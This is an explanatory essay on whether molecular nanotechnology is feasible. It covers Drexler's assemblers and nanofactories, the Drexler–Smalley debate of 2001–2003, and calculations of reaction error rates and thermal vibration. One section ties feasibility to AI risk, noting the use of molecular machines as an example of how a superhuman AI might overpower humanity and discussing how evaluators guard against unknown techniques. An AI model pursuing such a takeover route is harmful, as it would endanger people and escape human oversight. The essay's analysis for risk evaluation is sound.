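# Is molecular nanotechnology feasible? The Drexler–Smalley debate, the evidence since, and what it means for AI risk

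## What molecular nanotechnology is and why its feasibility matters

Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way to manufacture things by using very small machines to guide reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a journal article in 1981 and developed it in two books, a popular one in 1986 and a technical one in 1992. Its central device is the molecular assembler, which would build a structure by holding molecules in position so that they react where the designer wants. Nobody has built one. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler and four other people who knew the field, and found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is feasible even in principle.

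### Chemistry by position

Atoms join into molecules through bonds, most of which consist of electrons that two atoms share. A chemical reaction breaks some bonds and forms others, and it happens only when the reacting parts meet in a suitable orientation and with enough energy. Chemists usually leave it to chance how the molecules meet. They dissolve their ingredients in a fluid, where heat keeps the molecules tumbling and colliding, and they influence the outcome by choosing the ingredients, temperature and catalysts.

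This works very well for small molecules and much less well for large irregular ones. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler asked how a chemist could replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a lumpy molecule. A small molecule drifting in from the liquid will react about as readily with any similar hydrogen nearby. The largest molecules that chemists of the time could make to a complex plan were chains, because a growing chain can have a single reactive end, and the next unit can attach only there.

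Drexler proposed using mechanical positioning to select where a reaction happens. A machine would grip the large molecule, the workpiece, and press a small reactive molecule against the chosen spot. Making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts is called mechanosynthesis. *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the working cycle planned by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who hope to do this with diamond. A molecular tool, meaning a molecule designed to hold, give up or remove particular atoms, approaches the surface of the workpiece and adds or removes one or more atoms. It then withdraws and is reloaded for the next step. Positioning can determine which bond reacts, but not which arrangements of atoms are stable, so even a perfect assembler could make only chemically stable things, and only those that some sequence of workable steps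 can produce.

Most of the proposals concern diamondoid, which in this debate means diamond and other stiff, strongly bonded solids such as silicon carbide and sapphire (in ordinary chemistry it means a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons). Each carbon atom in diamond bonds to four neighbours in a rigid three-dimensional network. That stiffness would make strong products, and the machines that build them need it too, because heat keeps every part of a molecular machine vibrating and a floppy arm would swing its tool past the target atom. Proteins, from which living cells make most of their molecular machinery, are floppy by comparison, and they stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook.

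One instrument, the scanning probe microscope, can already do some positioning. It moves an extremely sharp tip across a surface and senses either a tiny electric current between the two, in the scanning tunnelling microscope, or force, in the atomic force microscope. The tip can also move atoms, and researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in individual xenon atoms. Xenon binds only weakly to the metal beneath it, so this was still far from making strong bonds at chosen sites. The work was also slow, and it used a single tip on a bench-sized apparatus.

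The word "nanotechnology" no longer refers mostly to molecular nanotechnology. Firms and governments apply it to almost any work near the scale of a nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre, or the width of a few atoms. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) recalled that researchers who already studied small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy distinguished molecular nanotechnology from such work by the programmable manufacture of large objects. A carbon nanotube or a piece of folded DNA may have every atom in place, but neither is a system that builds what a data file specifies. The commercial success of nanoparticles and coatings is therefore very little evidence for or against the feasibility of assemblers.

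### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility in a talk at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, imagined starting with ordinary machinery and using it to build smaller machinery. An operator would control a set of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, use them to make hands a quarter of that size, and continue, making ten copies at each stage, until a billion tiny factories were running in parallel. He also asked whether people might eventually arrange individual atoms as they liked, except in chemically unstable arrangements, and saw nothing in the principles of physics against it. He said very little about the chemistry, only that a physicist would make a substance by putting the atoms where the chemist asked for them.

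*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed building machines from the molecular scale up. Cells already contain machinery with atomically exact parts, such as the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. In this plan, engineers would first learn to design new proteins, then build protein machines that position reactive molecules, and then use those to make a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which could work without water.

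The obvious obstacle was that chemists could not yet predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler answered that engineers only needed to understand enough proteins to get useful designs in a reasonable number of attempts. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences, so even if only a tiny fraction folded predictably, designers would have a vast number to choose from. He argued that anyone who denied that advanced molecular machinery was feasible must believe that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build second-generation machines.

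Drexler admitted that he was arguing by analogy with nature and past technology, not by mathematical proof. The analogy is weakest for the step from protein to stiff materials. Drexler remarked in 1986 that no cell makes diamond fibre, and the physicist Richard Jones later told Open Philanthropy that he doubted whether hard machinery could be developed from soft machinery.

*Engines of Creation* brought the idea to general readers and named the assembler. Drexler then tried to support the idea with calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), which has chapters on thermal vibration, errors, energy loss and mechanosynthesis, and designs for bearings, gears and whole manufacturing systems. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), the first book explored the limits of what might one day be possible, while the second applied a more conservative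 standard to a narrower range of machines.

### The assembler and the nanofactory

The two books also describe different machines, and critics and defenders often have different ones in mind.

The assembler Drexler described in 1986 is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape, conveyors bring in molecules and energy, and the arm adds atoms to the workpiece. With several arms, a small computer and some chemical processing equipment, the assembler becomes a self-replicator, a machine that can make a working copy of itself from available materials and energy. Drexler imagined such systems, each smaller than a bacterium, thickening the fluid in an industrial vat until it looked like milk. In his example, they gather around a seed that holds the plans for a rocket engine, link up into a scaffold of the right shape,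 build the engine and float away.

Drexler wanted assemblers to copy themselves because building anything large enough to see in a reasonable time would take an enormous number of arms. By his estimate, a single arm placing a million atoms a second would have had to start in the time of the early dinosaurs to finish a fly by now.

The nanofactory proposed in 1992 is a fixed installation, perhaps small enough for a desktop. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two longstanding proponents, summarise the design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A solution of small organic molecules enters through devices that sort and orient them. Mill-like mechanisms, each repeating the same operation, join the molecules into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms then fit these blocks into larger ones, and successively larger machines repeat the process over about ten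 stages. Drexler estimated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make a kilogram of product in about an hour. The whole factory could make the parts for another, but no single device inside it could copy itself.

By 2006 Drexler was calling the earlier approach needlessly complex and inefficient, and he wrote that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines. But *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* don't divide neatly into the earlier and later approaches. *Engines* already describes a sheet of fixed arms that builds a solid layer by layer, and *Nanosystems* includes, as Freitas and Merkle note, a free-floating "minimal assembler" of about 20 million atoms. Critics also had some basis in Drexler's writing for the idea of a machine that can make anything. In *Engines*, published in 1986, he used "Universal Assemblers" as a heading and wrote that assemblers would let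 people build almost anything natural law allows, although his notes to the book add that they could not build everything that could exist.

Whether an objection matters depends on which machine is being discussed. A free-floating replicator has to carry its own instructions, controls and chemical processing in a speck of matter, while a factory can draw power, cooling and purified ingredients from outside, so doubts about fitting everything into such a small space apply only to the replicator. Doubts about mechanosynthesis apply to both machines, since both need a tool that can put atoms where they belong, reliably and many times over. The chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known opponent, raised doubts about mechanosynthesis but aimed them at self-replicating robots.

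### The arithmetic of replication

Drexler's replication example became the most famous calculation in the subject. He put the parts of a replicator at less than 150 million atoms in total and then assumed a billion, to leave a margin. If the machine places a million atoms a second, it needs

10<sup>9</sup> atoms ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

to make a copy, a little under seventeen minutes and roughly what a bacterium takes in good conditions. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 such periods. If only the original machine did any building, it would produce 36 copies. If every copy also builds, the population doubles each time and reaches 2<sup>36</sup>, about 69 billion.

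A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kilograms, so 69 billion of them would weigh little more than a milligram. Drexler calculated that if the doubling continued, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, but he immediately added that the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before. Popular retellings tended to leave out this limit and describe "grey goo", a swarm that eats the world. Drexler himself held that sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials.

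He based the speed on fast enzymes, some of which process almost a million molecules a second, and on the scaling argument that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one can move back and forth about fifty million times as often. The comparison with enzymes is optimistic, because an enzyme repeats one reaction and an assembler would have to move, change tools and follow a program. But the result does not depend much on the exact speed. A machine a thousand times slower would copy itself in about twelve days and reach 69 billion copies in about fourteen months, though all of this arithmetic assumes that the machine works at all.

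Nanofactories used in place of the swarm could still multiply exponentially. If a one-kilogram nanofactory can make another in an hour, and each new one can do the same, there would be 1,024 after ten hours, weighing about a ton in total, provided that someone keeps supplying power and raw materials.

### Why the answer matters

Molecular nanotechnology would make many products far cheaper. According to Open Philanthropy, it would probably also make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and in large numbers with a very small industrial base.

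Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible also matters to arguments about artificial intelligence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used molecular machines as an example of how a superhuman AI might overpower humanity. People who judge what an AI system could do have to decide which actions are possible. Unknown-science risk is the danger that an AI acts through a technique that its human evaluators are unaware of or believe to be impossible. Evaluators who wrongly dismiss a feasible technology will leave a gap in their safeguards, but they cannot decide what to guard against if they accept every imaginable technology as feasible.

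The definition covers both technologies that nobody has built but that would obey known physical laws, and technologies that rest on a regularity nobody has discovered. A nuclear chain reaction was of the second kind in 1890, when a physicist could not have calculated that uranium would sustain one because radioactivity was still unknown. Feynman had this difference in mind when he told his audience that he was not inventing anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the laws were not what physicists think.

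The machines that molecular nanotechnology proposes have not been built, but known physical laws would mostly govern them. According to an introductory text from Drexler's Foresight Institute, people could have conceived and analysed the technology, though not built it, with scientific knowledge already forty years old. Experiments may still show particular surfaces and tools behaving in unexpected ways, but established quantum mechanics would most likely explain that behaviour. Calculation could therefore settle in principle whether the technology is feasible, but this is difficult because physicists can write down the equations for a large collection of atoms and still be unable to solve them exactly.

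Four questions tend to run together in this debate, and a yes to one of them leaves the others open.

- **Does physical law permit the machine?** This concerns whether positional assembly could work reliably despite heat, quantum effects and unwanted reactions, supposing that someone had the finished machine in hand.
- **Can it be reached from present tools?** Building the first assembler without an assembler may be far harder than running one, and a possible machine need not have a practicable route leading to it.
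- **How much experiment would that take?** Calculation might settle most of the design in advance, or each stage might need years of trial and error in the laboratory.
- **Could an AI shorten the path?** Better design and faster analysis would help most where thinking is the bottleneck, and much less where the work has to wait for instruments, materials and the results of physical trials.

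## The exchange between Drexler and Smalley, 2001 to 2003

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are closed cages of carbon atoms, and spent years campaigning for a national nanotechnology research programme. He said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him interested in the subject. But he came to believe that Drexler's assemblers could not exist, and the two men argued about this in public from 2001 to 2003.

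Smalley wrote a two-page article for *Scientific American* in September 2001, and Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal online later that year. Drexler then wrote open letters in April and July 2003. On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, reprinted the April letter with a reply from Smalley, an answer from Drexler and a closing letter from Smalley. In his introduction, "Nanotechnology," Baum (2003) described the four letters as a debate over whether assemblers are physically possible.

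Smalley wrote in the subtitle of his Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, that assemblers would "never" arrive.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In the article, Smalley first calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything. The philosopher Otávio Bueno quotes this calculation in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. Smalley concluded, as Drexler had, that useful assemblers would have to copy themselves. An assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second, so after a minute there would be 2<sup>60</sup> assemblers, or about a billion billion.

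Drexler and his colleagues objected that *Nanosystems* assumed a million operations a second, and that diamondoid machines running a thousand times faster would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. At Drexler's rate, the sixty doublings would take about seventeen hours. The slower rate makes the swarm less alarming but doesn't affect whether an assembler could work.

The objections to assemblers themselves concern what happens where the tool meets the workpiece. Finney (2001), who copied long extracts from the article to a mailing list, preserves the reasoning behind what Smalley called the fat fingers problem. It comes to this:

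1. The bonds at a reaction site depend on the exact position and identity of all the atoms close by, usually between five and fifteen of them.
2. A machine that inserts one atom must therefore control all the others as well, and it needs a separate manipulator for each.
3. The site is only about a nanometre across, and manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so there is no room for that many.
4. Therefore no machine can have complete control of the chemistry, and mechanical assemblers are impossible.

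The first and third steps are hard to dispute, but the second is wrong. Atoms near a reaction site mostly stay in place because they are bonded to their other neighbours. Freitas and Merkle, who co-wrote the rebuttal, point out that many reactions have only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip moves the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already formed an individual chemical bond with a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1999.

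Chemists can make an exact product without complete control over its atoms. Every molecule of aspirin has the same arrangement of atoms, although no chemist has ever guided one of them into place. Freitas and Merkle likewise write that "atomically precise" describes the product, not the method of making it. To avoid any crowding at the tip, they suggest making parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary chemistry and using the machine only to assemble those parts. This would reduce the number of mechanical steps, but the parts would still have to react where they join, so Smalley's worry would still partly apply.

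The sticky fingers problem is that a tool must attract an atom to carry it, and the attraction remains when the tool has to release the atom. Smalley wrote that release at the right spot would "often be impossible", and then that the problem was fundamental and unavoidable. The second claim does not follow from the first, because if release is only often impossible, some combinations of tool, atom and surface do work, and a designer can use those. The rebuttal accepted that the problem is real for some reactions but denied that it affects all of them.

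A tool can release an atom if the atom ends up more strongly bonded to the workpiece, or if some movement weakens its bond to the tool. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes a calculation of a three-step sequence of this kind, which Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle had published in 1998. The tool in their calculation carries a carbene, a carbon atom with fewer bonds than it can normally form, which is double-bonded to the rest of the tool.

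- The tool moves the carbon atom towards a pair of bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface, where it reacts without having to cross any energy barrier.
- The tool turns through 90 degrees. A double bond consists of a sigma bond, with its electrons lying between the two atoms, and a pi bond, which exists only while the electron clouds of the two atoms line up side by side. A quarter turn destroys that alignment and breaks the pi bond.
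- The tool pulls away and breaks the sigma bond, which leaves the carbon atom on the diamond.

This was a calculation about one reaction, which nobody had performed in a laboratory. But it is a specific answer to the question of how a tool could let go. Smalley never discussed it, although a picture of essentially this reaction accompanied the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

### Whether the ribosome settles it

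Drexler and his colleagues' main counterexample was the ribosome. It holds each amino acid next to the end of a growing protein chain, joins the two and releases the result, and the proteins it makes have a definite atomic structure. They argued that if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems for any molecular machine that builds by positioning, the ribosome would have them too.

That is a good answer to both objections as general claims, since a molecular machine can evidently do exact work without a manipulator for every atom and can let go of what it holds. It is a much weaker argument for Drexler's own machines. The ribosome makes the same kind of bond every time, between building blocks that the cell has chemically prepared, and it works in water, where random thermal motion brings its supplies, so it doesn't show that a stiff arm in a vacuum could build diamond.

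The ribosome probably did not contradict anything Smalley really believed, either. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he described the fat and sticky fingers in nearly the same words he would use four years later. He then added that the robot's finger would need a catalyst or enzyme at its end, "and then I think you can do it." In another passage from that year, which Bishop (1997) quoted on a mailing list, Smalley wrote that the robot assembler "almost certainly will work" on scales above one nanometre, so his doubts were about the smaller scales where bonds form.

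Smalley's 2001 article was more sweeping than the view he had held in 1997 and returned to in 2003. He had said much the same about enzymes before the exchange began, though Drexler's supporters treated his later remarks about them as a retreat under pressure. The article's argument about fingers was poor, and Smalley had a better one available.

### The open letters

On 16 April 2003, Drexler sent an open letter to Smalley and to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. Drexler's assemblers would position reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and they "neither have nor need" what he called Smalley fingers. He asked Smalley to help correct the record and suggested that Smalley might support calls for an independent scientific review. He ended by quoting Smalley's remark that a scientist who calls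 something impossible is probably wrong.

Drexler's complaint about fingers was justified, because the reactions in *Nanosystems* generally use a single tip, and even Merkle's more elaborate schemes use at most four reactants held on tools. But his letter contained almost no chemistry. He referred Smalley to twenty years of publications and did not describe a single reaction that an assembler would carry out.

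Smalley promised a reply within a few weeks, and when more than two months had passed, Drexler wrote again. In *Toward closure*, Drexler (2003) set out three of Smalley's public statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers. In March 2003 he told the President's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time, with molecular perfection. Drexler took the 2003 statement as an apparent withdrawal of the 2001 one and invited Smalley to confirm it.

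Smalley's statements are more consistent than they look if he was thinking of catalysts and chemical synthesis in 1999 and 2003 and of robot arms in 2001. Drexler's wording was similarly ambiguous. He wrote in April that he had never proposed manipulating individual atoms, and in July that he argued for "atom-by-atom control". He meant control over where each atom ends up in the product, but a reader could easily have taken the phrase to mean picking up atoms one by one, as Smalley apparently did.

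### Enzymes and water

When Smalley did reply, in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he apologised for any offence and said he was glad they agreed that the fingers were impossible. He first tried to extend his old argument, saying that a reactive molecule contains several atoms, so controlling it should take even more fingers than controlling a single atom. Drexler answered that the bonds between a molecule's atoms already hold it together, which seems right.

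Smalley then took up Drexler's comparison with enzymes and ribosomes. If an assembler used tools like those, he agreed, it could do precise chemistry. But he wanted to know where the enzymes would come from, how the machine would pick the right one, and how it would notice when one was damaged. His main point was an argument that Bueno calls Smalley's dilemma:

1. An assembler needs tools that work like enzymes.
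2. Enzymes work only in water.
3. Tools that work in water cannot make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, so an assembler using them could not make a radio or a laser.
4. Tools of this kind that worked without water would depend on a chemistry that has eluded chemists for centuries.
5. Therefore an assembler is either limited to roughly what living things can make, or it rests on science that does not exist.

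The second premise is false. Foresight Institute cites a 1984 *Science* paper by A. Zaks and Alexander Klibanov showing that many enzymes also function in organic solvents without water. A few, such as some lipases and alcohol dehydrogenases, can act on vapours with no liquid present. Ray Kurzweil made the same correction in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), on the day the letters appeared.

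Smalley's third premise also confuses the stability of a finished material in water with the stability of the fragments used to build it. Copper pipes carry water for decades, and factories routinely plate copper from watery solutions, so instability in water cannot be what keeps cells from making copper parts. For diamond and similar materials, the difficulty is that water would attack many of the reactive fragments proposed for building them, such as the carbene in Walch and Merkle's calculation. The proposals avoided this problem from the start by having the tools work in a vacuum.

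Much chemistry works without water. Manufacturers grow diamond films by chemical vapour deposition, in which a hot gas containing carbon reacts at a surface. In his reply, printed by Baum, Drexler cited this as one of the methods that mechanosynthesis would build on. He added that chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do what a solvent or the inside of an enzyme does in ordinary chemistry. Mechanical positioning would also help by holding the reactants in the best orientation while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second.

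But the evidence about enzymes in solvents supports Drexler less than his supporters supposed. Living cells had made and folded those enzymes in water, and the enzymes carried out their usual sorts of organic reactions; they did not build silicon or diamond. Vapour deposition does produce diamond, but it deposits carbon all over a surface rather than at chosen sites. Smalley was wrong that a tool as selective as an enzyme would need water, but he was right that nobody in 2003 had one that worked dry and made strong solids.

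The dilemma is also an odd argument against assemblers, because an assembler that has to work in water is limited but still possible. Drexler's 1981 plan began with such machines. The difficulty in that plan is getting from wet machines to dry ones, and neither man said much about it.

### The path of a reaction

Smalley made his best argument in his closing letter, in a passage better known for comparing chemistry to love. He wrote that you cannot make two molecules react as you wish by pushing them together, just as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love that way.

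The position of one atom takes three numbers to describe, so the arrangement of *N* atoms takes 3*N*. In his 1997 interview, Smalley had used the example of twenty atoms, which gives sixty dimensions. A reaction is a route through this space from the arrangement of the starting materials to that of the product. A rigid tool can move in only six ways, three of position and three of rotation, so in Smalley's example the machine does not directly control at least fifty-four of the dimensions. Smalley agreed that something would react when the arm pushed, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He told Drexler he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions and products that work reliably could be anything but "a very, very short list."

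Richard Jones thought that molecular nanotechnology (MNT) would be much harder than its supporters believed, but he wrote one of the better replies to Smalley. *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (Soft Machines) argues that Smalley's reasoning would also rule out ordinary chemistry. Chemists don't steer the molecules in a flask through sixty dimensions, yet their reactions often give a good yield of the desired product.

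Jones explained this by picturing the energy of the atoms as a landscape. The starting materials lie in one deep valley and the product in another, with a pass between them. The atoms could in principle take any route, but climbing the surrounding mountains takes far more energy than they are likely to have, so nearly all that cross go over the pass. Side reactions correspond to other passes. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other on a tool limits how the atoms can move, which should simplify the landscape.

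He also mentioned an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a reaction that joins two iodobenzene molecules into biphenyl. He thought this was the kind of reaction Smalley's argument would exclude. But the experimenters worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and they had to drive the chemical steps by passing electrons through the tip, because pushing the molecules together was not enough.

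How much a wrong pass matters depends on its height. If two reactions start from the same place and are otherwise similar, the rate of the unwanted one divided by the rate of the wanted one is roughly

e<sup>−Δ*E*/*kT*</sup>

where Δ*E* is the extra energy the unwanted reaction needs and *kT*, the typical energy of heat, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. With a difference of 0.1 electronvolts, about one attempt in fifty goes wrong. With 0.5, it is about one in 280 million. Drexler's example of a replicator had a billion atoms. If each took one step to place, the larger difference would leave three or four mistakes in the whole machine, and the smaller one about twenty million.

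Reactions with a large enough difference must exist, and a machine could use them, so it is wrong to say that mechanical positioning can never produce the intended result. This does not show how many suitable reactions there are, or whether they include every step needed to build something useful. Smalley's argument still stands as a claim about how many reactions are suitable, because in that form it no longer depends on fingers or on water. The only way to test it is to go through the reactions.

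Drexler had anticipated this problem. He wrote in his reply that when the conditions give the wrong product, the designer must choose other conditions or another product. This is sensible advice, but a designer who keeps following it may run out of alternatives. Drexler said that positional control would work for "suitably chosen reactants" and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

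Philip Moriarty, a surface physicist at the University of Nottingham, wrote in *Nanotechnology* (2005) that computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules was "demonstrably valid" as a concept. But he thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry that the assembly routines would need for each material. He noted that nobody had yet carried out even the most basic reaction in the book, the mechanical removal of a single hydrogen atom. He expected that mechanosynthesis could be made to work only for a narrow range of carefully chosen materials, and he considered the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything fundamentally flawed.

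A short list of reactions might still be enough. Diamond is repetitive, so a few reactions, repeated many times, might build a large piece of it. But a machine part has edges, corners and curved surfaces, where atoms have different surroundings, so a reaction that works on a flat face may fail there. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which supported Drexler, argued that a manufacturing system could duplicate itself with a capability much narrower than making every substance. If that is right, Smalley's argument rules out the universal assembler of *Engines of Creation* but not the diamondoid nanofactory. Nobody in the exchange worked out how many reactions a nanofactory needs, so they could not determine whether the list was too short.

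### Concessions and unanswered questions

By the end of the exchange, Smalley had accepted that enzyme-like tools can do precise chemistry and that a robot arm can cause a reaction. Both points contradict the strongest reading of his 2001 article, though he did not withdraw it. Drexler had agreed that a machine with a finger for every atom was impossible, a minor concession because he had never proposed one. He also said that nanofactories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Smalley ignored this and ended his last letter by attacking the idea of self-replicating nanobots.

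Drexler treated several of Smalley's questions about damage and errors as engineering problems. He wrote that computers would handle control, conveyors would handle transport, and redundant parts would compensate for component failure, and he referred again to his book. This is reasonable for a factory, which can have spare machines and switch off broken ones, but he did not explain how a molecular machine would detect a misplaced atom. His one sentence on the route to a nanofactory gave a version of his 1981 plan that begins with self-assembled molecular machines working in solution.

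Smalley never discussed the published calculations on mechanosynthesis, and he declined to take up the proposal for an independent review. In his final letter he treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement, which is not an argument. He finished by describing essays from Houston-area schoolchildren who were worried about nanobots, and told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children."

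The two sides also disagreed about who had to prove what. Freitas and Merkle argue that one workable design is enough to establish feasibility, while someone who claims impossibility must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. This is a fair reply to the claim that assemblers can never be built. But an incomplete design does not establish feasibility, and Kurzweil, who was firmly on Drexler's side, acknowledged that no one had yet fully specified an assembler. In 2003 neither Smalley nor Drexler had proved his position on whether assemblers were possible.

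### Why the two men talked past each other

*Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004) is a four-page set of letters from eight readers, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 26 January 2004. One of the readers was Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He had already concluded, in a statement reproduced in Foresight Institute's *CRN*, that Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's machines could not work. In the same statement, he acknowledged that no one knew the limits of what an enzyme-like chemical system could do.

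Academic readers were more interested in why the exchange had settled so little. Bueno attributes this to incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for rival views that share no standard for judging between them. He finds it in their theories (mechanical for Drexler, chemical for Smalley), their concepts of an assembler, and their methods. Drexler wanted to show that a device breaks no known law, while Smalley wanted effects that someone could produce and detect in a laboratory. On this reading, Drexler succeeded by his own standard and failed by Smalley's, and choosing between the standards means taking a side in advance.

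Bueno observes that both men accepted that building an assembler would take instruments such as scanning probe microscopes. He infers that anyone assessing whether assemblers are possible should also consider what such instruments can produce. He finds Smalley's approach more adequate on this basis, but adds that this does not establish Smalley's criticisms of Drexler.

The description fits the tone of the letters quite well. Smalley wrote that Drexler had walked out of the room where they were discussing real chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world", and Drexler did write more about conveyors than bonds in his reply. Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent (2004) found a similar contrast in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, where she wrote that Drexler and his opponents all took inspiration from living systems and described them as machines, but had very different views of those machines.

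Bueno's diagnosis still seems overstated. Drexler's reply dealt with chemistry as well as mechanics. He wrote about reactants, neighbouring chemical groups and transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates, and the reaction coordinate Smalley mentioned belongs to the same body of theory. Bueno's preference for Smalley's approach also doesn't follow from the need for instruments. Engineers needed rockets to reach the Moon, but they could calculate that the trip was possible before they had a rocket that could make it.

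Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, hold the press partly responsible. They class *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific" media, which depend on close ties to scientific journals but also address a wider audience. They argue that editors at such publications recruited Drexler and Smalley into a larger effort to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions. The point-counterpoint format suited the question of whether assemblers are possible better than the question of which reactions work, and a reader could finish the four letters with a firm opinion about assemblers without learning the energy barrier of any reaction.

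## Calculations from known physics

When Smalley asked how an assembler would do real chemistry, Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems*. The book is a long set of calculations about machines that nobody could build in 1992, and it reports no original laboratory work. Drexler calls this approach exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to argue that a machine could work before anyone can build it.

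### Exploratory engineering

Drexler compares the method to early work on spaceflight. In a passage that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces, he pointed out that engineers in the early twentieth century could not yet make large aerospace vehicles, although physicists already understood rocket propulsion. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could therefore calculate a rocket's performance without designing parts such as the fuel pump. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, a rocket that starts at 7.4 times its final mass gains about 8 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Gravity and air resistance raise the required ratio, but a rocket with several stages can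 still reach orbit.

Drexler chose machines that existing theory describes well. He limited *Nanosystems* mostly to stiff, strongly bonded structures working at room temperature, and left out nanoscale electronics and reactions driven by light. He then applied textbook physics, added a safety margin where the theory was uncertain, and preferred to risk rejecting a workable design rather than accepting an unworkable one. If his calculations are right, they set a lower bound on what future engineers could achieve, perhaps with quite different designs. They don't establish when engineers could reach it or by what route. Drexler described his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (Overcoming Bias).

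Stiff materials make the calculations more trustworthy. A protein can fold into many shapes with nearly the same energy, so a small error in the computed energies can lead to the wrong predicted shape. A cage of strong bonds has essentially one shape, and the same error would change the predicted positions of its atoms only slightly. But Drexler concedes in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that these structures, though easy to model, will be among the hardest to make. With present technology, he writes, researchers have to choose between devices they can hope to build and devices they can reliably model. *Nanosystems* analyzes devices of the second kind, so nobody could check its predictions by making one of the parts.

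### How far heat moves a tool

Heat keeps a molecular tool vibrating around the place where its arm holds it. If the arm behaves like a spring, physicists can calculate the size of this movement from two facts. The average energy of heat in one direction of movement is half of *kT*, and a spring with stiffness *k*<sub>s</sub> stores an energy of ½*k*<sub>s</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> when something displaces it by a distance *x*. Setting these equal gives the standard deviation of the tool's position, which is also the formula Robert Freitas uses in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*:

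σ = √(*kT* / *k*<sub>s</sub>)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, meaning a force of a billionth of a newton moves the tool a tenth of a nanometre, σ is 0.020 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tool's position is typically off by about an eighth of a bond length.

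Drexler thinks careful design can achieve more than 20 newtons per metre, which reduces σ to 0.014 nanometres. The tool's typical error matters less than how often it strays far enough to reach the wrong atom. He takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance. Pushing a spring of 20 newtons per metre that far takes 54 times *kT*, and heat supplies that much energy with a relative probability of e<sup>−54</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>23</sup>. At 10 newtons per metre, the typical error is only about 40% larger, but the energy needed falls to 27 times *kT* and the probability rises to around one in 10<sup>12</sup>, which is hundreds of billions of times higher.

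The arm in *Nanosystems* is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. Freitas and Merkle count about 4 million atoms and 49 parts in it, excluding the base. A solid diamond rod of that size, fixed at one end, would have a bending stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, so the arm could lose five-sixths of that stiffness to its joints and hollow spaces and still have 20 newtons per metre. An ordinary plastic rod of the same size would be about a thousand times less stiff, and thermal motion would displace its tip by nearly 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond.

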